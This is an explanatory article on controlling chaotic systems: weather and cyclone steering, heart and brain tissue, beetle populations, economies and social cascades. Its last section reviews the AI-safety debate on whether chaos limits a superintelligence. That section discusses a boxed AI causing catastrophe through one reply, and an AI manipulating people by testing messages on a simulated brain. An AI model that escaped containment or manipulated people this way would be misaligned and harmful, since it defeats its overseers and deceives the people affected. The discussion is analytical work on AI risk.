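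Sawada and colleagues say theirs was the first published test of this kind on a realistic model of the atmosphere. They simulated a tropical cyclone in a region 2,000 kilometres square, with a grid spacing of 5 kilometres and 50 levels of height, for a total of 8 million grid points. The controller made 100 forecasts and measured wind, humidity and temperature every hour at every second grid point in each direction. The assumed measurement errors were very small, at 0.1 metres per second for wind, and no real network measures the atmosphere nearly this densely or accurately.

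Once an hour for three days, the controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the eye. The goal was to raise the central pressure from about 955 hectopascals to 960, which would mean a weaker storm. Sawada and colleagues ran the experiment six times, restricting the intervention to a smaller share of the grid points each time. The storm weakened in every run except the most restricted one. In the successful runs with small interventions, the controller removed vapour about 250 kilometres from the centre. Less moisture then reached the ring of clouds around the eye, where condensing water releases the heat that drives the storm.

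Because the controller chose a new area every hour, it could treat less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean surface had found that about 100,000 would be necessary. But it still had to remove about half a gram of vapour from every kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is roughly 290,000 tonnes of water for one hour's intervention. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment the nudges were far smaller than the measurement errors, but here they were about fifty times larger.

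Sawada and colleagues don't claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable. They simulated a single storm, gave the controller the same model that produced the storm, and left the success rate to later work. They mention surface films that slow evaporation as a possible tool, but how well these work on a real ocean is unknown, and moving the treatment every hour would be difficult.

Another group has used the theory of synchronisation, in which a signal from one chaotic system makes another follow it. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) applies the theory to open systems such as the weather. Data assimilation makes a model follow the atmosphere. Control would do the reverse, but new weather keeps entering any one region from outside.

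### A horizon that better data cannot extend

In the doubling map, each halving of the measurement error adds one step to the predictability horizon, so an observer with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as desired. The atmosphere may not allow this, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in the broad pattern. In a simplified model of turbulence that Lorenz published in 1969, errors in the smallest details quickly spread to slightly larger features, then to still larger ones, until they spoil the forecast of the largest weather systems.

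A short calculation shows why the total time can be limited. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, a swirl of width L turns over in a time proportional to L^(2/3), so a swirl half as wide takes 0.63 times as long. Suppose that an error needs about one turnover to spread from one size to the next, where each size is twice the last. If the final doubling takes a time τ, the whole journey takes

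T = τ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) ≈ 2.7 τ

The sum stays finite no matter how many small sizes are included. If τ is five days, for example, T is about 13.5 days. Each time observers halve the size of the smallest details they measure, they extend the forecast by less than the time before. The first halving adds about three days, the tenth about an hour and the twentieth less than a minute.

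The real atmosphere follows this pattern only roughly. For features larger than about 400 kilometres, the wind's energy falls off more steeply with decreasing size, and theory then suggests that each doubling takes about the same time. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) called Lorenz's finite limit "the real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary sensitive dependence. They considered it an open question whether the full equations of fluid flow have such a limit in the strict mathematical sense, but thought that simulations and actual forecasts supported it for errors of practical interest.

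In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, published in 2026, the atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig tested how small differences grow in ICON, a conventional forecasting model that solves the physical equations. They started several simulations of the same day with initial differences a thousand times smaller than the uncertainty in today's forecasts. In the most detailed version, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold within twelve hours, mostly where it was raining. The growth then slowed, and after two days the energy was doubling about once a day.

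They also varied the size of the initial differences, using coarser versions of the model because the detailed one needed too much computing power. Reducing the differences to a tenth of today's uncertainty steadily lengthened the useful forecast. Further reductions helped less and less, up to a limit of about 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate. All the simulations began from the same day in June 2021.

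If this limit is real, nobody can choose the weather more than about two weeks ahead with a single action, however good the instruments. The limit is shorter for a nudge to a single cloud. The nudge's effect grows fast at first, but so do the errors in every other cloud, and Selz and Craig report that the cloud pattern becomes completely unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours of a tiny disturbance. To affect a storm several days ahead, an operator therefore has to push something larger than a cloud, which takes more energy. A feedback plan avoids the limit by continuing to observe and correct, as Miyoshi and Sun's controller did for over a hundred circuits.

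### Forecasting models that learn from data

Searching for a good nudge requires many forecasts, and conventional models need a lot of computation to produce each one. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), which tests control on a very simple model of the atmosphere's circulation, describes searching a full physical model for the best time, place and size of a nudge as impractical. Neural networks trained on past weather make the search easier, since many now forecast about as well as conventional models with a small fraction of the computation. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses one of these networks to find changes to the present weather that would alter the rainfall forecast.

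A search for small changes that would steer the weather is only as good as the model's response to small changes. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, examined Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to match the leading conventional one. Tiny differences in its starting conditions grew much too slowly, which would wrongly imply that better data could extend a forecast without limit.

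A 2026 study tested six learned weather models, and none reproduced the growth of tiny differences in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora showed no fast early growth. GraphCast and GenCast showed some, but it came from numerical noise, mostly rounding errors, and had no connection with rainfall. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed fast growth on graphics processors, which they were designed for, but none on ordinary processors.

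Selz and Craig think the training data are the main cause. The models learn from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times as large as the tiny differences in the test, so the data don't show what such a small difference does. Most of the models are also trained to minimise their average error, which favours similar forecasts from similar starting points.

This currently seems to do no harm in everyday forecasting, because the errors in the starting data are so much larger. But it matters to anyone who uses a learned model to check a proposed nudge. A small disturbance to some clouds might appear harmless in Aurora even though it would grow quickly in the real atmosphere. Aurora would also make the result of a large, deliberate push look more certain than it is, because it leaves out the fast-growing errors that would compete with the push.

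Vonich and Hakim (2025) argue instead that the two-week limit may reflect poor starting data more than the atmosphere itself. They used GraphCast to find the starting states that would have best forecast past weather, and obtained useful forecasts beyond 30 days. However, the search used the later weather, which no forecaster has in advance. The improvement was also much smaller when they put the same starting states into Pangu-Weather, so some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. Since GraphCast misrepresents how tiny differences grow, its long forecasts are weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for that long.

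### Proposals to redirect storms

Aurora also provides some of the evidence for weather jiu-jitsu, a recent proposal to make a small disturbance days before an extreme event, for instance by seeding clouds, and let the instability of the jet stream amplify it. Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* describes simulations by Qin Huang, Moyan Liu and Upmanu Lall, who used Aurora and atmospheric circulation models. In the simulations, a disturbance one week before Hurricane Sandy reached the coast in 2012 moved the storm's track by about 200 miles and kept it mostly offshore. Other disturbances raised the lowest temperatures of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10 °C and cut the water carried by a 2022 storm system over California by 5 per cent.

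Selz and Craig found that all the learned models, including Aurora, reproduce the slower growth of large-scale differences. A push to the jet stream would grow in this way, so the simulated shift in Sandy's track may be roughly right. But Aurora lacks the fast growth of small errors, so its simulations are poor evidence of how reliably the same push would work a week ahead. Huang told Gizmodo that the aim was only to show that a small disturbance produces a measurable shift.

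Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, pointed out that using less energy means acting earlier, so that the disturbance has time to grow, which makes the outcome less predictable. He does not know the best compromise. He also noted that the altered track brought Sandy dangerously close to Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, whose residents might well sue. Hoffman and colleagues had foreseen a similar conflict, in which sparing New Orleans a hurricane could deprive Midwestern farmers of rain.

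Testing the proposal outdoors would be difficult, because nobody can observe what a treated storm would have done untreated. Hoffman and colleagues suggested publishing two forecasts in advance, one with the treatment and one without, each with its range of uncertainty. The result would count as evidence only if it fell clearly outside the range for the untreated storm. They thought forecasters could already do this for simple, steady rain, but that hurricanes would take another 10 to 20 years.

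None of these groups has yet tried to steer real weather. According to The Debrief, Huang's group proposes to start with simulations of past floods and droughts, then run regional pilot studies while international bodies work out rules, and only then begin limited operations. For the first field experiments, Huang envisions trying to steer a storm that stays over the open ocean, far from any populated coast. She said a working system would have to recalculate and correct the storm's path at every step.

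## Hearts, animal populations and societies

Nobody has equations for a heart, an insect population or a market that are as reliable as the equations for the weather. Anyone who wants to control one of these systems must learn its behaviour from recordings, as the experimenters did with the metal ribbon. Recordings of living things are usually shorter and noisier than those of the ribbon.

### Heart tissue and brain slices

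Garfinkel and colleagues (1992) applied the idea behind the OGY method, which came from physics, to living tissue in *Controlling Cardiac Chaos*. They kept part of the wall between the two lower chambers of a rabbit's heart alive in a warm solution and added ouabain, a drug that disturbs the heart's rhythm. The tissue began to beat by itself, first regularly, then in repeating patterns of two or more beats. In about 85 per cent of the preparations, the beating finally became irregular. This phase lasted at most several minutes before the electrical activity stopped permanently, so the controller had little time to learn.

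As with the ribbon, the experimenters plotted each reading against the one before it, this time using the intervals between beats. The irregular beats traced an extended shape on this plot. The unstable fixed point was a steady rhythm that the tissue could not maintain. As the intervals moved away from this point, they alternated between too long and too short.

The OGY method adjusts a parameter of the whole system, but the experimenters found none that they could change quickly enough. They moved the system's state instead, using almost the same equations. A computer spent 5 to 60 seconds locating the fixed point and its stable and unstable directions, then waited for the rhythm to come close to that point. It then triggered the next beat slightly early with an electrical pulse, timed so that the interval fell on the stable direction. The computer could only shorten intervals, because a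 pulse cannot reliably delay a beat.

In 8 of 11 runs, control turned the irregular beating into a nearly regular pattern, typically one that repeated every three beats. The experimenters never obtained a completely steady beat, because the corrections were not accurate enough. When they switched the control off, the irregular beating returned. Pulses at a fixed rate, close to the average rate of the successful treatment, never restored a regular rhythm and often made the rhythm worse. Irregular pulses whose timing did not follow the correct rule also failed, so timing mattered as well as the number of pulses.

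In two runs, control slowed the average heart rate, even though each pulse shortened the interval between two beats. Very long intervals tended to be followed by very short ones, so preventing the long ones removed the short ones too. Someone who judged the treatment by the effect of a single pulse would have predicted a faster heart rate.

Garfinkel and colleagues cautioned that the relevance to human patients was "not established". In people, drugs of this kind would probably cause such severe irregularity only at lethal doses.

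Schiff, Jerger and colleagues (1994), in *Controlling chaos in the brain*, used similar techniques on a network of neurons kept outside the body, which fired in spontaneous bursts. They could make the bursts more regular or, by reversing the strategy, less regular. They hoped to apply the techniques to the places in the brain where epileptic seizures start. But pulses at a fixed rate also made the bursts more regular, though in a different way, so this experiment is weaker evidence that the special timing was necessary than the rabbit heart experiment is.

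Later attempts on slices of rat brain ran into practical difficulties. Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus*, used more robust versions of the method, including one that followed slow changes in the tissue. They still had to stimulate the slices often, and could control the bursts tightly only for short stretches. Schiff and others had meanwhile tried ordinary feedback, which doesn't require finding an unstable orbit. Gluckman, Nguyen and colleagues (2001), in *Adaptive Electric Field Control of Epileptic Seizures*, continuously adjusted an electric field in proportion to the neurons' activity and reduced seizure-like events in brain slices.

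### Patients, and the dispute over chaos

The best result in people comes from Christini, Stein and colleagues (2001), in *Nonlinear-dynamical arrhythmia control in humans*. They paced the hearts of five patients so that the tissue carrying each beat from the upper to the lower chambers alternated between faster and slower conduction. They then used timed stimuli to stabilise conduction at a steady speed between the two, and succeeded in 52 of 54 attempts.

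However, a rhythm that alternates regularly between two values is not chaotic. It can still have an unstable state to control, as the logistic map at r = 3.2 shows. Left alone, this map settles into an alternation between 0.513 and 0.799. It also has a fixed point at 0.6875, where small deviations change sign and grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step. An operator can hold the state there with the same control law that works at r = 3.8. The experiment therefore shows that timed corrections can stabilise an unstable rhythm in a human heart, but it does not show control of chaos.

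Researchers also dispute whether the irregular rhythms in the tissue experiments were chaotic. Garfinkel and colleagues argued that random beating would have filled their plots without any structure, and that the tissue had first passed through repeating patterns, as many systems do on the way to chaos. But a random process can also approach a point and move away from it by chance, and the recordings were short. *Controlling Nonchaotic Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control Techniques* (Christini and Collins, 1995) shows that chaos control can make a model neuron fire more regularly even when noise, not chaos, causes its irregularity, so successful control does not prove that a system is chaotic.

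The dispute over chaos extends to the dangerous arrhythmias. According to Physics Today's *Nonlinear dynamics of heart rhythm disorders*, beat-to-beat alternation leads to arrhythmias when different parts of the heart alternate out of step, and not through the classic route to chaos. *Effects of Pacing Site and Stimulation History on Alternans Dynamics* (2013) notes that several mechanisms can cause fibrillation, the uncoordinated quivering that stops the heart from pumping, and that researchers have not settled how the transition to it happens. The answer matters less to an operator who only wants to maintain one unstable rhythm, because the corrections work whether or not the system is chaotic.

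A whole fibrillating heart is much harder to control than a piece of tissue, because irregular waves travel through all of it at once. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart* explains that controlling this kind of chaos requires many control sites. Doctors instead use a single large shock, typically 1,000 volts and 30 amperes for 12 milliseconds, or about 360 joules. The institute is developing sequences of weak pulses to replace this shock. Its *Chaos Control* reports some success with simple sequences but says they need further work before the energy savings matter in the clinic.

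In *Chaos control in cardiac dynamics* (2024), Suth, Luther and Lilienkamp tested better timing of weak pulses in four computer models of flat sheets of heart tissue. The pulses often ended the chaos when they came just after the average voltage across the tissue had reached a low point. The researchers aimed to stop the chaos altogether rather than hold the tissue on one of its unstable orbits. In December 2025, Echeverría-Alar and Rappel still described practical methods for stabilising these waves as limited in *Boundary-driven delayed-feedback control of spatiotemporal dynamics in excitable media*.

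### Beetles in bottles

The clearest biological test used flour beetles, which experimenters can keep in small bottles of flour and count every two weeks. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae, so the number of beetles at each stage affects the others. *Chaotic Dynamics in an Insect Population* (Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues, 1997) described the beetles with three equations, for larvae, pupae and adults. The experimenters raised the adult death rate and varied the number of new adults, and the populations went from steady numbers to cycles to chaos. The equations had predicted this whole sequence, which is stronger evidence for chaos than one irregular record would be.

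Desharnais, Costantino and colleagues (2001), in *Chaos and population control of insect outbreaks*, then asked whether adding a few beetles could damp the swings. They first used the equations to find the states in which a small change would matter most. According to their later chapter, *Nonlinear stochastic population dynamics* (Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues, 2005), a small difference can grow about fiftyfold in two weeks at the most sensitive states, while at the least sensitive it shrinks to just over a third of its size. The sensitive states have few larvae, few adults and many pupae.

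The rule was to add three adults whenever a count found at most 150 larvae and at most three adults. This works because adults eat pupae. The experimenters had set the conditions so that the number of pupae surviving to adulthood was

survivors = P · e^(−0.35·A)

where P is the number of pupae and A the number of adults. With 200 pupae and two adults, about 99 pupae survive. With three more adults, only about 35 do. The next generation of adults is then about a third of the size it would have been, and the surge of larvae that follows is smaller.

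The experimenters added no beetles to nine populations for 132 weeks, then divided them into three groups of three for the next 78 weeks. One group received three adults whenever it was in the sensitive region. A second received three adults whenever it was outside that region, to test whether adding beetles at any time would have the same effect. The third received none.

In the first group, the swings became much smaller, and the numbers settled well below the peaks in the other two groups. The second group kept swinging widely, even though it received extra beetles more often. The experimenters watched all nine populations for another 54 weeks after the additions stopped, and the large swings returned, as the equations had predicted. The chapter shows one typical population from each group and gives no single figure for the size of the effect. With only three populations per group, the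 evidence comes mainly from the agreement between the predictions and the differences in timing.

Adding three beetles was a small change compared with the outbreaks it prevented. But the rule applied only when the bottle held three or fewer adults, so each addition at least doubled the number of adults.

The experimenters had spent years building and testing their equations, and they kept the temperature, humidity and food constant. They knew of no attempt to control an abundant wild species in this way, and thought that doing so would require a model that could make accurate predictions.

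Because a population consists of whole animals, one that stays within bounds and follows fixed rules has a finite number of possible states. It must eventually repeat itself, so strictly speaking it cannot be chaotic. The beetle records showed traces of such repetition, in a cycle of six counts that the ordinary equations had not predicted. But even in the bottles, random births and deaths kept disturbing this cycle, and the populations showed a mixture of the cycle and the predicted chaos. *Estimating chaos and complex dynamics in an insect population* (Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues, 2001) therefore argues that any claim of chaos must take account of chance events and of uncertainty in the estimated equations.

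### Chaos in wild populations

Ecologists long thought chaos was rare outside the laboratory, and one earlier survey found it in only 1 of 634 records. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, suspected that surveys had missed chaos because of their methods. Most had fitted equations in which a population's next size depends only on its present size, and so treated the effects of predators, food and other species as noise. Rogers and colleagues instead reconstructed the system's state from several past counts, much as the ribbon experimenters had used delayed readings.

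Researchers tested six methods of detecting chaos on simulated records that they knew to be chaotic or not, and discarded three that were wrong too often. They applied the other three to 172 records of wild populations, each with 30 to 197 counts. The most cautious method classified 34 per cent of the records as chaotic, and the other two classified 41 and 51 per cent. When the researchers limited the most cautious method to current population size alone, it classified about 10 per cent as chaotic. Chaos was most common in plankton, at around 80 per cent of records, and least common in birds and mammals, at under 20 per cent.

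The true share of chaotic populations could be higher than the measured 34 per cent. In the simulations, the cautious method missed 29 per cent of chaotic records and wrongly classed 4 per cent of the others as chaotic. If these error rates also held for real populations, the true share would be about 45 per cent. Longer records also showed chaos more often, in 58 per cent of those with at least 70 counts.

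However, many of the records were not independent, since nearly all the plankton came from one place. If each location counts once, 12 of 57 were chaotic (21 per cent). Aaron King, an ecologist who had worked on the beetles but not on this survey, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the group had looked for chaos "in a more sensible way". Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, give a theoretical reason to expect chaos. In their model of many competing species, chaos generally appears if the species affect each other strongly and newcomers prevent extinctions.

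If many wild populations are chaotic, then small, well-timed changes could in principle influence them strongly. But the survey provides neither the equations nor the regular counts that the beetle experimenters relied on, and a record of 70 counts is not much data for learning how a population responds to interventions.

### Economic records

In the 1980s, economists began to ask whether chaos could explain business cycles and movements in share prices. *The Aggregation-Theoretic Monetary Aggregates Are Chaotic and Have Strange Attractors* (Barnett and Chen, 1988) reported chaos in measures of the US money supply. But *The Statistical Properties of Dimension Calculations Using Small Data Sets* (Ramsey, Sayers and Rothman, 1990) re-examined such results and found that the evidence disappeared after correcting for the bias that short records cause. Other economists found patterns that simple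 linear rules could not produce, but little sign of chaos. For share prices, *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (Hsieh, 1991) attributed most of these patterns to the tendency of large price changes to follow large ones and small changes to follow small ones.

Short records cannot settle the question because of how the tests work. Many of them estimate the dimension of the attractor, which should be low if a few simple rules produce the data. The usual method compares every pair of recorded states and counts how many lie within a distance r of each other. If the attractor has dimension D and extends over a distance R, the share of close pairs is about (r/R)^D. A record of N states contains about N²/2 pairs. To see how the count changes with distance, the economist needs at least some pairs that are ten times closer together than R, which requires roughly

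D ≤ 2 · log₁₀ N

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) showed in *Fundamental Limitations for Estimating Dimensions and Lyapunov Exponents in Dynamical Systems* that the number of data points limits the dimension that can be reliably estimated. Fifty years of quarterly figures give 200 points, so estimates above about 4.6 are not reliable. Even pure noise can therefore look like a system with a modest number of variables.

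Measuring the Lyapunov exponent takes even more data, because the economist must find recorded states close to a typical state and see how quickly they separate. This takes about 10^D observations for an attractor of dimension D. If the dimension is 5, that means 100,000 quarterly observations, or 25,000 years of data. There are far more observations of share prices than of national accounts, but news keeps disturbing prices, and changes in laws, technology and trading habits alter the system.

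The same limits prevent these tests from ruling out chaos. The more basic problem for someone who wants to control an economy is that they have no reliable map of how it responds. In *How to control a chaotic economy?*, Hołyst and colleagues (1996) applied the OGY method to a model of two competing firms whose equations they knew exactly, but that result does not transfer to real firms.

### Music charts and comment votes

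Experiments on groups of people can avoid the problem of short records, because the experimenter can run the same situation several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where they saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

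Popularity was more unequal in these worlds than among the independent visitors, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the others' rankings varied widely. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among independent visitors but first in one world and 40th in another.

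These charts diverged without anyone steering them, because early visitors happened to make different choices and later visitors responded to the counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately reversed the displayed popularity of the songs partway through. Most songs then moved towards their false ranking, but the very best ones recovered over time, and visitors downloaded less music overall. Even this large intervention did not make the false ranking last.

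Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller push in *Social Influence Bias*. Over five months, they randomly gave some of the 101,281 comments on a news website one extra positive or negative vote as soon as they appeared. An extra positive vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote positively and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. An extra negative vote had no lasting effect on the average score, because other readers corrected it. The positive effect varied by topic.

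This is good evidence that one small early input can shift a collective result, because the experimenters chose at random which comments received it. But the 25 per cent is an average over thousands of comments whose scores varied for many other reasons, so it does not mean that the experimenters could have picked one comment and made it succeed.

A small early change can shift the average outcome of a process even when individual outcomes remain unpredictable. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Adding one red ball at the start raises the average final share from a half to two thirds. Red still ends up in the minority one time in four, and nobody can tell in advance when that will happen. Adding the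 ball when the urn holds fifty of each colour raises the average by only half a percentage point.

The urn isn't chaotic, since random draws decide its path and small differences in the shares do not grow exponentially. It leaves out much about songs and comments, but it explains why a planner needs much less knowledge to shift an average than to choose a particular result. A planner that could add one vote to each of ten thousand comments could shift the average without predicting what happens to any of them, but to choose a particular result it would have to predict how individual people respond.

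### Thresholds and cascades

Small actions can also have large effects in systems where small differences don't grow exponentially. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, one needs 1, one needs 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed 1 other needs 2 instead, the first person starts and nobody follows.

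The two crowds are almost identical, but their outcomes are very different. The difference comes from a cascade, in which each step triggers the next, and it depends on a gap at one particular point. If two people in the crowd had needed only 1 other, changing one of them would have made no difference. Most small changes to most crowds have little or no effect, whereas almost every small change to a chaotic system eventually alters its path.

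A heartbeat also depends on a threshold. An electrical pulse above the threshold triggers a full beat, powered by the tissue itself, and a weaker pulse triggers none. The pulses in the rabbit experiment were twice as strong as the threshold. Each pulse had a large immediate effect because it exceeded the threshold, while the instability of the rhythm allowed a few well-timed beats to change the pattern.

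Using a threshold requires different knowledge from steering a chaotic system. Someone using a threshold must know that the system is close to it and on which side, but often doesn't need to keep correcting the system once it has crossed. Pushing harder than necessary usually produces the same result, whereas in a chaotic system a push of the wrong size produces a different one.

Halving the action is one way to distinguish chaotic sensitivity from a threshold effect. In the doubling map, half the nudge takes one more step to produce the same difference, whereas near a threshold, half the push may produce nothing, however long the operator waits.

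## Does chaos limit a more capable planner or help it?

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether chaos protects people from a very capable AI or gives it more power over them. The dispute often starts from a story in which someone keeps an AI on an isolated computer and can only talk to it. One of its replies slightly changes the tone of voice the listener uses with the next person they meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in catastrophe.

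Heninger and Johnson retell the story in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They know it only from conversation and found no written version. They call the argument ridiculous because the chain of events would at some point pass through a chaotic system, and no intelligence could predict the outcome. They add that few people's views on AI depend on the story. It is still a useful test case because it is an extreme version of a reviewer's worry that a planner will choose a tiny action to cause a large and distant effect.

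### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly uncertainty defeats prediction in a simple chaotic system. A ball moves between three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are at least 5 centimetres wide. Suppose the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of where the player expects it. It then hits a slightly different part of the curved surface, where the angle differs by at least d/R. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap, its position is wrong by at least

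d(next) = (2L/R) · d = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. At that rate, an error of an atom's width, 10^−10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss altogether. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than about an atom's width, so Heninger concludes that 12 bounces is the limit for any intelligence.

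The limit on prediction comes very soon. A ball moving at 1 metre per second would make the 12 bounces in about 0.6 seconds. With a camera accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, a player could predict fewer than five of them. An instrument a hundred thousand times more accurate would add only about seven bounces.

Heninger then draws a broader conclusion: "If you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. Yet he also describes professional players who play consistently well. They catch the ball on a flipper, one of the levers at the bottom of the table, and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Heninger thinks this confirms the limit, because the players succeed by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. His critics see a counterexample, because the players have a reliable strategy even though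 nobody can predict the exact course of the game.

### How much room there is above human skill

The more serious use of the argument is to consider how far an AI could surpass people. Heninger and Johnson compare three games. In tic-tac-toe, people already play almost perfectly, so a machine can't do much better. In chess, computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player, human or AI, can plan beyond a few bounces, so an AI would need to get its advantage from faster reactions or from avoiding the chaos. If many important tasks resemble pinball, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have a smaller advantage than people often assume.

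Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had made a related argument in 2022. They claimed that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that even the best planners have to rely on rules of thumb for long-term goals. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

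Heninger and Johnson think this conclusion is probably wrong. Finding good rules of thumb and applying them well is difficult, so a more intelligent planner may still do it better. The Swedish figures might only mean that leaders need other skills, such as charisma, which the people with the highest test scores do not always have. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On this view, chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but does not remove it.

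Heninger and Johnson also concede that many systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove they are chaotic. They add that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, and operators can sometimes choose which of a system's patterns will occur. They say even the weather is partly controllable if the operator adjusts the inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty. Their example, cloud seeding, is weak because Project Stormfury failed to establish a reliable effect on storms. But the need for daily adjustment clearly shows how a feedback plan differs from a fixed one.

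### Predicting and controlling a person

The tone-of-voice story begins with a human listener, so it matters whether brains are chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence and finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at every scale, from single neurons to networks. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal whole-brain activity show chaos or noise. The evidence for chaos is clearer in epileptic seizures, during which small differences double in roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

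If ordinary brain activity is similarly sensitive, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Heninger and Johnson argue that this would rule out one kind of manipulation, in which an AI tests many sentences on a simulated listener and then says the most effective one to the real person.

Controlling a chaotic brain would be hard too. The controller would have to supply signals of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos magnifies, and supply them faster than the disturbances grow. If disturbances among single atoms matter, the controller would have to act on atoms inside the brain. If they average out at some larger scale, such as the firing of neurons, the disturbances that matter come from outside, through the senses, and another person or an AI can supply some of them. Nobody knows which is the case. Heninger and Johnson judge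 complete control of a brain impossible either way.

But manipulation rarely requires complete control. A con artist only needs to know that enough people who hear a certain story will hand over money. Some experiments that Heninger and Johnson cite suggest that the right signal can make a response more predictable. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but switch to a repeating pattern when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. The retina responds the same way to each flash of a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second, but responds chaotically above 15. A planner could therefore look for messages that produce predictable responses and ignore the rest of the brain's activity. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how much the most skilled human manipulators have achieved, but had not done so when they wrote.

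### Control without long forecasts

The independent writer Gwern argued the opposite, that instability makes a system easier to control. In 2025, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted Gwern at length to answer the claim that chaos limits AI. Predicting a chaotic system by observation alone takes ever more precise measurements, but someone who can act on the system needs only to notice when it approaches a point where its path could go either way, and steer it away. Miyoshi and Sun's controller works this way, nudging the Lorenz system only when a forecast shows it crossing to the other wing.

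Suppose an electromagnet under a pinball table could push the steel ball back on course after every bounce, guided by the camera that is accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, as Heninger calculates, it would reach about 0.05 millimetres before the next push. Small pushes could then keep the ball between the bumpers indefinitely, although nobody could predict its unaided path for more than five bounces. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces follows as much from the assumption that the player cannot touch the ball once it is among the bumpers as from the ball's sensitivity.

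Gwern adds that speed of control, accuracy of prediction and strength of action can substitute for one another. In the pinball example, if the camera's error is ε and the magnet acts once every n bounces, the largest correction it has to make is roughly

p ≈ ε · 5^n

With ε at 0.01 millimetres, the error to correct is 0.05 millimetres for a push after every bounce and 1.25 millimetres for a push after every third bounce. For a push after every fifth bounce it is 31 millimetres, more than the radius of a bumper, and by then the ball may have missed a bumper and left. A magnet that acts after every third bounce needs 25 times the strength of one that acts after every bounce, or a camera 25 times as accurate. The strength or accuracy needed grows much faster than the delay, because the error multiplies again at every bounce. A planner that limits itself to tiny actions gives up strength, and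 can make up for it only with speed and accuracy.

Gwern's example is a tokamak, a nuclear fusion research machine that confines a very hot, turbulent gas with magnetic fields. The gas would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it, but fast and fairly simple control systems keep it in place. They control only what matters for confinement, without predicting or removing all the turbulence. However, the magnets in a large tokamak weigh hundreds of tonnes, so the example is better evidence that unstable systems can be controlled than that negligible actions can control them.

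Gwern also claims that sensitivity is "conserved", so a system that is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive at others. This is true of some systems, such as the flour beetle model, but not of chaotic systems in general. The doubling map, for example, doubles every small difference wherever the state is. So a planner can't count on finding insensitive regions where it can leave a system alone.

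*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection to the argument from chaos. If chaotic systems are common and planning requires predicting them, then humans should not be able to plan either. Since humans can plan, the world must contain a good deal of predictable structure. According to the post, to show that an AI could not gain much, a sceptic would have to argue that humans have already found nearly all of this structure, and also rule out every way of altering or avoiding chaotic systems.

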